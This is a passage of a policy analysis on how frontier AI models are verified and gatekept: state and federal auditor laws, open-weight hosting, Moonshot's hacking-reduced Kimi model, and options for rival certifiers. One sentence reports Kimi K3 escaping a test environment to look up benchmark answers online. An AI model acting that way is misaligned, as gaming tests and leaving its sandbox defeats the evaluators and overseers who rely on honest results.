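Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors can apply for IVO status, what it will expect of them, and how they can lose the status. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires only these criteria and procedures by that date, so the first IVO could come later. The Next Web, however, reported that the agency must certify IVOs by then. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result.

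The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO. Hiring one would help a developer mainly in court. If somebody claims that a model caused harm, an audit under a standard identified through the law counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. Earlier drafts had two more ambitious provisions, neither of which survived. The January version would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Another version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, had an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went well beyond the legal minimum.

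AB 1405 is stricter but covers a narrower activity. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Auditors must disclose their methods and qualifications and pay a fee that covers the state's costs. The state does not examine their competence before registering them, and it must make clear that registration is not an endorsement. It can remove an auditor from the register for misconduct after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem.

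Registered auditors may not assess their own work or have financial ties that would compromise their independence, apart from a reasonable fee. They must also list anything they could not examine, which would show readers of the audit if a developer had withheld evidence. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company, not to the public. An earlier version of the law also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit, but the final law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

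Most unofficial testing should remain legal without registration. If a university laboratory measures whether Larkspur's model can help a hacker and publishes the result, it is testing the model's abilities, not Larkspur's compliance with California law. It is less clear whether a laboratory would have to register if a campaign group paid it to check whether Larkspur had followed the safety plan that state law requires it to publish. The laboratory would be assessing compliance for somebody else, so the law's wording might cover it even though Larkspur was not the customer. A court might well see a ban on publishing such a report as a limit on free speech, but a small laboratory might not want to pay for the lawsuit.

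### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would go much further. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in the House in July with Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members. The bill draws on a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

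The duties in the new bill depend on a developer's size. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and sorts their developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual audit, no licence needed |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus continuous assessment by a licensed IVO |

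The annual auditor would check whether a company had followed its own safety plan, while the IVO would judge whether the plan and the company's precautions were good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines the test as whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree, because they would have to guess the probability of something that has never happened and put a value on benefits that nobody has yet seen.

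A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. The developer would choose one and, in practice, pay it. The bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. IVOs would have a legal right, which METR lacked at OpenAI, to access the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. They would also have to report any significant limit on what they could examine.

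At least every six months, an IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide unfavorable findings. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. The developer would then report to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original assessment and publish a redacted copy. This timetable would not stop the developer from releasing a model in the meantime.

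If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Only the Secretary could then suspend the model, and could do so without any finding from an IVO. A favourable report would not prevent a suspension either, although the developer could use it as evidence. The limits on the Secretary's power are more useful to developers:

1. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary must usually give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but may skip this in an emergency.
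2. The developer can request a hearing within ten days and must get a decision within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. A final order needs written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a fresh finding.
4. A court can overturn a final order, but generally can't review a provisional one before the final order exists.

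The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials acted against Fable in June for that reason, they would have had to follow the procedure. But Fable was unavailable for at most 35 days, so the whole episode could have happened under one provisional order that no court could review. Officials could also avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as a danger to national security short of a catastrophe.

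The bill partly follows the advice of Bova and colleagues. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments to check an IVO's findings, much as technicians repeated auditors' measurements in Gujarat. But IVOs would be almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could sue only over death or serious physical injury. This immunity would make the work insurable, but the Under Secretary would be nearly the only person able to punish a careless IVO.

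Certifiers without a licence could still publish, but they would lack the IVOs' access and immunity, and a very large developer couldn't use their work to satisfy the IVO requirement. Large developers would also have to file their ownership and contact details and pay a fee before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. Unlike China's filing system, this one includes no power to reject a complete filing, so the register would identify companies without approving their models.

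Under the bill, states could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date for this restriction. California's SB 813 would probably survive because it imposes no duty on developers. AB 1405 might also survive because it regulates auditors, but they could have much less to audit if the state's requirements for developers disappeared.

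LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, wanted the committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face attack. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) notes that the bill was competing for attention with dozens of other AI bills. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

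### New York, Virginia and the bills compared

The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would require large frontier developers to hire a verifier each year. The verifier would check whether the developer had followed its own safety plans, whether the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk matched what the verifier had found, and whether the developer had redacted too much from its published documents. Until 2029, a developer could choose any verifier without financial ties to it. After that, the verifier would need accreditation from a state office.

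Verifiers in New York would publish a summary of their findings, and the developer would have to link to it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer publishes the IVO's report, so the developer also decides first what to redact. The public is more likely to read unfavorable findings in the verifier's own words under New York's approach.

Virginia has only ordered a study of how independent verification organizations (IVOs) might work. The governor approved the measure in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

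| Measure | Who licenses | Who pays | Can a verdict permit or block release? | May others still publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | State agency | Usually the company assessed | No | Yes |
| California AB 1405 (law) | State agency registers auditors | Usually the company assessed | No | Yes, except for covered audits from 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Developer | No, but it can prompt an emergency order | Yes |
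| New York S. 10373 (bill) | State office, from 2029 | Developer | No | Yes |
| Virginia HB 797 (study) | Nobody yet | Not settled | No | Yes |

All four measures that deal with actual audits let the company being assessed choose its assessor, at least from a list. None adopts central assignment and payment of assessors, the arrangement best supported by the evidence from Gujarat.

### Who wants licensed verifiers?

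Fathom, a campaigning organisation, has done the most to promote independent verification organisations (IVOs). The California Senate's analysis of SB 813 lists Fathom as the bill's source, meaning that it proposed the bill. Fathom (2026) also welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework yet for outside verification.

Third Way's Sexton would give the main job to a better-funded public agency, partly because private auditors may lack access to classified information. The FRONTIER Act does not solve that problem, because it gives IVOs a right to the developer's records but not to the government's.

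Anthropic has supported both unofficial and official checks. It gave METR wide access during its latest delay and suggested that a law could let the official testing centre decide when a pause is needed. OpenAI's dealings with METR suggest that it accepts outside investigators when it can negotiate their terms, which is weaker than supporting a legal right of access.

Other software companies are more reluctant. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, has long argued that companies should assess their own high-risk AI systems, and that compulsory outside audits are premature without settled standards. Industry associations including TechCA also opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*. The two Californian laws lend some support to the argument about standards. SB 813 sets up working groups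 to identify standards, and AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised ones only where they exist. But audits also help an industry find out what its standards should be. METR, for example, worked out methods for its inquiry while it was under way.

### Relief for the gatekeeper, or a longer reach?

Licensed verifiers could take some work off a small official testing centre. They would bring their own staff, and developers' fees would pay for the computing power. If there were five very large developers, the Under Secretary would receive at least ten assessments a year without having to carry them out. The government would still have to license the verifiers, read their reports and settle disputes over redactions.

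IVOs would do much less for a developer waiting for permission. Neither of this summer's official delays came from a shortage of testers, and no IVO could have ended either one. The FRONTIER Act's deadlines and hearings might have helped, but a legislature could adopt those without creating IVOs.

IVOs would also give the gatekeeper much more information. The executive order's review covers a model shortly before release, whereas IVOs would also follow how a company used its models internally. Officials would receive their reports at the same time as the company, and the most alarming findings within three days. This would improve safety, since many of this summer's incidents happened before release, but it is close to the opposite of the check on the gatekeeper that an alternative registry would provide.

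The licence also gives officials influence over IVOs. Suppose the Commerce Department has suspended Larkspur's model and an IVO concludes that the danger was imaginary. The same department decides whether that IVO stays in business. The bill requires specific grounds for revoking a licence and allows for expert panels, but one ground is that technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete, which would be easy to allege and hard to disprove. METR and the British institute don't need a US licence, so they can contradict the government more freely, but they lack the IVOs' right to see the evidence.

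## What happens when models are hosted outside the approved channel?

People can already get highly capable models without involving the gatekeeper, because some developers publish their models' weights on public websites. Hosting is therefore the one kind of alternative registry that operates on a large scale, and the US government has mostly left it alone. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. A host can't offer a closed model that the gatekeeper refused last week, but it may offer an open one about as capable later in the year, and nobody can recall that model once it has been released.

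### What the hosts check

Hugging Face, an American company, runs the largest site for sharing models and listed more than two million of them by late 2025. Anyone with a free account can upload one. The site automatically scans files for malware and accidentally included passwords, and puts a warning beside those that look suspicious. Many developers now use a file format called Safetensors, which stores only numbers, because some older formats can also contain code that runs when a user loads the model.

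These checks protect the person who downloads the file. They don't measure what the model can do, so a file that passes them may still contain a model that is very good at helping hackers. The Hugging Face listing for a leading Chinese model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, shows the model's size, licence and files, along with a "custom code" label, but includes no judgement that the model is safe to release.

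Hugging Face also has a content policy, which it enforces mostly after complaints. In 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board, but people had reportedly already downloaded it more than 1,000 times. Developers can restrict their files to people they approve, but those people can pass the files on.

The Chinese technology company Alibaba launched the model-hosting site ModelScope in 2022. ModelScope has mattered more since 2023, when the American site Hugging Face became unreachable from mainland China. It has to follow Chinese rules on online content, including political content. Neither site would have to obey an order from the other's government to remove a model. Many Chinese developers publish on both, so a model that a government has removed from one site can stay available on the other.

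### The American exemption

The secret White House framework for reviewing new models excludes open models. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and states that it does not restrict open models after their release. Dahlkamp and colleagues described the exempt models as "lower-cost", but other reports don't mention a price limit. Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that the exemption applies to open models from American companies such as Nvidia.

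Trump's AI framework couldn't have done much about Chinese models anyway, because it relies on companies wanting Washington's goodwill. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two leading Chinese open models. The exemption therefore matters mainly for American open models, which are further behind the frontier than the best Chinese ones.

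During the 30-day review of a closed model, the developer would have to limit its own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Oddly, a company about to release its model's weights publicly would have none of these duties.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends treating closed and open models differently because they have different lifecycles and security properties. It argues that identical treatment would create paperwork without giving equal protection. This is a fair argument against claims that officials can supervise an open model after its release, but a much weaker one against testing the model beforehand, when the developer has the only copy and can still decide not to publish it.

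Officials seem to have had doubts too. In the week of the White House briefing, they told industry that they might extend the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). About a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) said the White House was reportedly preparing to do so. Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that by September Washington had also debated a ban and decided against it. Because the framework was secret, outsiders couldn't check whether it still exempted open models.

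### How much time a refusal buys

The best open model trails closed models by months rather than years, which makes open models harder for the gatekeeper to ignore. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open model, was 177 days behind.

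Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found an average gap of four months in general capability since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models in hacking, which is what the American review tests for, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

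How far open models appear to lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be closer to the truth, though it is still less than a year.

Both of this summer's official delays ended well before an open model would have caught up. If a refusal lasted a year, however, open models of similar ability would arrive, probably from developers in another country, while the refused model was still off the market. The gatekeeper would then be protecting the public from only one of several sources of the same danger.

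Early access to the best closed model still matters, because six months is long enough for banks, hospitals and software companies to repair many of the weaknesses that a new model can find. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, therefore goes too far in concluding from the narrowing gap that it hardly matters who gets access. But the time for repairs is getting shorter, as the British institute warns in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. An open model can also be dangerous without matching the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update.

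### Moonshot checks its own model

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training so that the open release would not advance hacking capability beyond what already existed. No outside body had asked for this or had to approve the result.

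Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
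| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Even with them, it was far better at hacking than its predecessor. Its score rose by 47.7 percentage points instead of the 57.2 it would have gained without the cuts, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. One reason the loss wasn't larger may be that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, and presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

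Moonshot deserves some credit for making its model worse at something customers might pay for and publishing the figures. But its standard is relative. A developer that promises only to stay behind the frontier can release a more dangerous model each time somebody else advances it. When the American gatekeeper clears a powerful closed model, it also raises the limit Moonshot set for itself.

The company's restraint is also voluntary. DeepSeek's rival model scored higher on the same test, and a developer that skipped such cuts could list its model on Hugging Face the same day. Draft Chinese export controls from October would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne. If the final rules treated publishing weights as an export, Beijing would become the gatekeeper for most of the best open models.

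### What the gatekeeper can no longer do

Like everyone else, officials can see an original release because the developer announces it, but they lose track of the model afterward. A hosted service keeps records of its customers and can spot suspicious use, but nobody keeps such records for a model on a private computer. People also retrain open models and share the results under new names, or keep them private.

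Nobody can require a developer to submit an open model for testing under a voluntary scheme that excludes such models. Some testing still happens before the weights are published. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for up to twelve days before the date it had promised to publish the weights, and outsiders could use that time to examine the hosted version. When the weights of the earlier K3 came out, the British institute's finding that the model's hacking skills were well behind the frontier was already public, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. But if the result had been alarming, the institute could only have asked Moonshot to wait.

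**Attaching conditions.** The White House could make OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to chosen partners because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers. Conditions on an open model depend on users' cooperation. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot released K3 under a restrictive licence. A large company will probably respect that licence, but a criminal won't. Guardrails are no more reliable, since users can remove them, and some open models have very weak ones to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI.

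**Withdrawing a model.** This ability is lost most completely. A download is a full working copy that never expires, doesn't need to contact the developer, and can be copied again. Deleting a host's page stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect existing copies. Removal is much more effective in the DNS, because resolvers keep the root's answers for only about two days. If ICANN removed a TLD, almost everybody's computers would soon stop finding it.

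A list of banned hashes would not solve the problem, because a file with even a slight change would evade it. People also move files to another host when the first one bans them. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for image-generating models, banned models that imitate real people after payment companies pressured it. Two months later the news site 404 Media found that users had copied more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

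In the summer of 2026, when officials heard about a jailbreak of Fable, they could have the model taken off the market almost immediately. By contrast, when Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, its weights were already public. Moonshot could improve its next model but couldn't withdraw K3.

Officials keep some influence through the companies that rent out computers, because most people can't run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own machines. Its 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each. Officials don't have this influence over people who run smaller models on their own computers.

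### When a name leads to the wrong file

Unofficial hosting of AI models also shares a problem with DNS, which is that someone else can take over an abandoned name. A model's name on Hugging Face consists of the account name followed by the model name, and many programs use it to download the files automatically. *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, showed that when an account disappears, somebody else can register its name, and programs that still use the old name can then receive the new owner's files.

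Unit 42's researchers registered some abandoned account names and uploaded test models under them. Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues still offered models under those names, so a customer who picked one would have run the researchers' code. After Unit 42 reported this, Google began checking daily for models whose original accounts no longer existed. The researchers did not report a real attack, but impostors have exploited trust in names more simply. In 2024 Forbes reported that users had downloaded a malicious model thousands of times from an account posing as the genetics company 23andMe.

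Hashes solve the first problem well, because someone who records the hash of the version they tested will notice if the name later leads to different files. Hashes don't help a newcomer who has never seen the genuine model. Signatures can, but only if the newcomer knows which key belongs to the developer.

The same name can also refer to different models on two hosts. vLLM, a popular program for running models, accepts a short name such as moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro and normally fetches the files from Hugging Face. A user can change one setting to make it fetch from ModelScope instead, much as a resolver's operator can point it at an alternate root. If different people owned the same account name on the two sites, the same command would deliver a different model depending on that setting. The Internet Architecture Board warned of this kind of confusion. The full web addresses would still differ,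 though, because each includes the host's domain name, and the official DNS root keeps those unique.

### App stores that have to allow rivals

Smartphone app stores are a working example of rival hosts that operate legally under a minimum check. Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to let iPhone users install apps from other companies' stores. Apple still examines every app first for malware and fraud, and checks that it does roughly what its developer claims. This process, which Apple calls notarisation, combines automated scans with human review and leaves out most of the App Store's rules on content and payments.

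In February 2025, a rival store called AltStore PAL offered a pornography app that Apple's own store would have rejected. AltStore's operators advertised the app as approved by Apple. Apple replied that it had only notarised the app, which is a minimum check, and did not approve of it. Such a check can let through products the checker dislikes, but the public may mistake it for an endorsement.

Apple runs the check itself, and rivals say it has used that position against them. In July 2024 it twice rejected the games company Epic's new store because some buttons and labels looked too much like the App Store's, then relented after Epic complained in public. Apple can also withdraw an app from a store it doesn't own. In 2025 it stopped AltStore PAL from distributing iTorrent, a file-sharing app, and cited rules on sanctions.

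Few people have switched to rival app stores. Epic wanted 100 million installations of its mobile store by the end of 2024 and reported 29 million across iPhones and Android phones. Setapp, another early rival, closed its iPhone store in February 2026 and blamed Apple's complicated and changing terms. Installation was also a large obstacle. Epic said 65% of people gave up partway through Apple's original warnings and settings, and that the figure fell to about 25% after Apple shortened the process under EU pressure. In April 2025 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Apple's fees and conditions for rival distribution broke the law, and Apple announced new terms two months later. Apple opened iPhones to rival stores in Japan that December, again requiring notarisation.

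Google has moved in the opposite direction. Android users have long been able to install apps from almost anywhere, but in August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to verify their identities even if they never used its Play Store. The requirement was to start in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and in other countries from 2027. Google said it had found over 50 times more malware in apps from the open internet than in those from its own store.

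F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for open-source apps, replied that the rule would end the project in its current form, because it can't force its contributors to register with Google. In November 2025 Google promised to let experienced users install unverified apps after extra warnings. It also planned lighter requirements for students and hobbyists.

| | Apple, for rival stores | Google, for apps outside its store | Hugging Face |
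|---|---|---|---|
| Main check | The app itself | The developer's identity | Malware in the files |
| Who enforces it | The phone | The phone | The website |
| Can it stop existing copies? | Often | Often | No |

Apple and Google can tolerate rivals because they control the phones, which block apps that lack the required approval. No comparable control exists for AI models, since a computer will run any weights its owner loads. Building chips that block unapproved weights would be a far more drastic step than licensing certifiers. The phone companies' experience is therefore a better guide to how a gatekeeper might treat its rivals than to how it might control open weights.

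### Who gains from open hosting?

Open models reach people whom commercial developers have little reason to serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with a small commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava plants with a model small enough to run offline on a phone. But these examples involve small or specialised models, so they're a poor argument for publishing the weights of a frontier model that is good at hacking.

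The economic argument does apply near the frontier. In September the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a widely used index and cost 60% as much, by Mozilla's calculation. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also adapt open models to their own needs and collaborate on them more easily. Moonshot adds that more organisations can use open models to inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

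Outside researchers benefit too, because they don't have to negotiate for access as METR did with OpenAI, but they still can't see everything. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the data and code used for training. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the full description of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Researchers can therefore establish what such a model does more easily than why it does it.

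Open hosting also protects users when a government cuts off access to a model for political reasons. If officials had aimed June's export controls at a model a company had already downloaded, the company could have kept working while it decided what to do about future versions. Countries that worry about depending on Washington have the same reason to keep copies of good open models.

Developers gain much less from this outlet than users do. If the gatekeeper refused Larkspur's closed model for political reasons, Larkspur could publish the weights, if the law allowed it. But competitors could then sell access to the model, and Larkspur could never correct a dangerous fault in the copies. Most companies that have spent billions on a model would rather negotiate, as Anthropic did over Fable. The threat to publish is therefore a weak check on an unfair gatekeeper, and the companies most willing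 to publish may be those that care least about the consequences.

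## What rules could keep the outlet and limit the loss of oversight?

Publishing a model's weights is a poor remedy for a developer with a grievance, so the law would have to provide a better outlet. Lawmakers could choose from at least six arrangements, ranging from a right to publish second opinions to a right to release a model without the gatekeeper's consent.

Two invented models from Larkspur, Wren and Adder, show how the arrangements differ. Wren is safe, but the gatekeeper has held it for 60 days without giving a reason. Adder would help criminals break into hospital computers. The gatekeeper refuses Adder, and four of the five private certifiers would also refuse it, but the fifth clears almost anything. Suppose Congress has made the gatekeeper's approval compulsory and a certifier needs 21 days to test a model. Larkspur keeps both models on its own servers, so it can still switch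 them off.

### Certificates that can't release a model

The simplest arrangement gives everyone a legal right to test models and publish the results. On day 21 a university laboratory reports that Wren is safe. Only the gatekeeper can release Wren, but the public now knows that competent outsiders found no danger. The lax certifier's praise of Adder does little harm, because the gatekeeper can ignore it and the other certifiers can publish warnings. Only the gatekeeper can order Larkspur to withdraw a model.

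A right to publish is of little use to a laboratory that can't get access to the model. In June, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would let developers share unreleased models with outside evaluators before or during the official review. Anthropic (2026) suggested that evaluators keep confidential information secret but otherwise be generally free to publish, even about the developer's conduct during the review.

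A second arrangement gives the certificate only one legal effect, which is that officials have 14 days after the gatekeeper receives it to publish their reasons for holding the model back. Larkspur would have an answer about Wren by day 35, and weak reasons would be easier to challenge than silence. The gatekeeper would still decide whether to release or withdraw the model.

The lax certifier could also demand reasons for the refusal of Adder, but officials would only have to write down what their tests found. Many such demands could still burden a small testing centre. The law could give this right only to certifiers with a good record, though somebody would then have to track those records.

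Some of the gatekeeper's reasons would involve classified intelligence. It could publish the type of danger and show the details only to a judge. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Judicial review of agency action* already allows this in American export-control cases, but it does not itself give anyone a right to go to court.

### Certificates that can

A third arrangement lets any licensed certifier clear models below a capability threshold, while stronger models still need the gatekeeper's approval. Larkspur can release Wren on day 21 if it is below the threshold, but if Wren is a frontier model, Larkspur gains at most a shorter queue for approval.

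Whether a threshold would catch Adder depends on what it measures. A threshold for hacking skills, like the one in June's executive order, should catch it, but one for computing power would miss dangerous models that were cheap to train. Anthropic proposed a computing threshold, combined with tests of a developer's size, but acknowledged that a threshold based on capabilities might need to replace it.

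If Adder fell below the threshold, the lax certifier alone could approve its release. The public would see a certificate, but only people who knew the certifier's record would distrust it. The certifier could revoke its approval but would have little reason to. The gatekeeper could withdraw Adder only if the law gave it a separate emergency power.

The fourth arrangement allows release when two independent certifiers agree, whatever the model's capabilities. Larkspur could release Wren on day 21 even if the gatekeeper had a political motive for holding it back. Adder would stay off the market because only the lax certifier would approve it. But a mistake by any one of the four honest certifiers would supply the second approval and allow its release.

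The public would have two reports to compare. The law could also provide that a model loses its clearance when either certifier revokes its approval, so either one could take the model off the market unless Larkspur found a replacement.

### Borrowing another country's approval

Under mutual recognition, Larkspur could use an approval from a public authority abroad. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has run a one-way version for medicines since January 2024. It considers decisions by regulators in Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States, but the scheme does not require them to accept British decisions.

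MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* (2025) describes these steps:

1. The company submits the foreign regulator's decision and assessment reports, along with the regulator's questions and the company's answers.
2. The MHRA makes a targeted assessment instead of repeating the whole review. It allows 60 days for straightforward applications (Route A) and 110 days for those with complications, such as a new type of active ingredient (Route B).
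3. If major objections remain, the application moves to a slower timetable, which can mean the ordinary one of 210 days.
4. The MHRA can reject the medicine if it finds the evidence too weak.

Several rules keep one regulator's mistake from spreading. The foreign regulator must have carried out its own full review, so a company can't use an approval that relied on another country's. Emergency approvals don't count. The company must also say whether any other listed regulator has refused or withdrawn the medicine, and why. Supplementary guidance from the MHRA requires the foreign reports to be complete, with nothing redacted except personal information.

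The scheme works roughly on schedule. MHRA (2026) reports these figures for September:

| Route | Target in days | Median in days |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, Route A | 60 | 60 |
| Recognition, Route B | 110 | 109 |
| Ordinary route, established medicines | 210 | 200 |
| Ordinary route, new active substances | 210 | 86 |

Recognition is not always faster. In one month's figures, new active substances took less time on the ordinary route than medicines on Route B, though the comparison is rough because the routes handled different mixes of medicines. Citeline's *UK's International Recognition Procedure* reports that companies with an EU approval can expect a decision within 60 days, while those with approvals from elsewhere may wait longer.

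Suppose the UK AI Security Institute had the power to approve models and had cleared Wren. A gatekeeper that copied Route A would have until day 60 to decide, so Larkspur might wait as long as it does now, though it would know the deadline in advance. Officials with a political motive could still reject Wren, but they would have to contradict a complete foreign review.

If a lax foreign authority cleared Adder, the gatekeeper could read the report, see that others had refused the model, and reject it. But under the EU's rules for medical devices, a single certificate would have allowed its sale in every member state. The public would learn of the disagreement if both authorities published their decisions. Each could withdraw the model only in its own territory.

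The biggest obstacle is the lack of suitable partners. Neither Britain nor the European Union approves models before release, and the American government is unlikely to rely on China's judgement.

### One gatekeeper, with deadlines and courts

The sixth arrangement improves the gatekeeper instead of permitting rival approvals. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to set clear procedures and let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional vote to overturn the decision. Londoño, who dislikes approval schemes, also wants a law limiting what officials can do. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a "transparent, fair, clear" process grounded in technical facts, as quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026).

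The order against Fable and Mythos met few of these demands. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including Russia and China, but covered foreigners from every country. An essay in the Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of export controls told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that no such review was necessary.

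Anthropic would also have struggled to challenge the order in court. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, a federal appeals court held that Congress had made the Commerce Department's decisions under its main export-control law "in effect, judicially unreviewable". In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the order's legal basis plausible but called the letter "standardless". He concluded that Congress must supply standards and a defined process if Washington wants to switch models on and off.

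Under a 30-day deadline, Larkspur would get a decision on Wren, with reasons. It could appeal a refusal, but a safe model might then wait months for a judgment, and judges often defer to officials on national security. The gatekeeper would still refuse Adder, and could still withdraw either model unless a court overruled it.

The law must also say what happens if the gatekeeper misses the deadline. OpenAI's proposal would let the developer release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on that proposal, objects that the check would then be weakest when the testers were busiest. She suggests a limited extension instead. The default matters less under OpenAI's proposal, which gives the government's testers no veto, than it would if approval were compulsory. In Larkspur's case, an overloaded gatekeeper could let Adder be released by falling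 behind, without even the lax certifier having looked at it.

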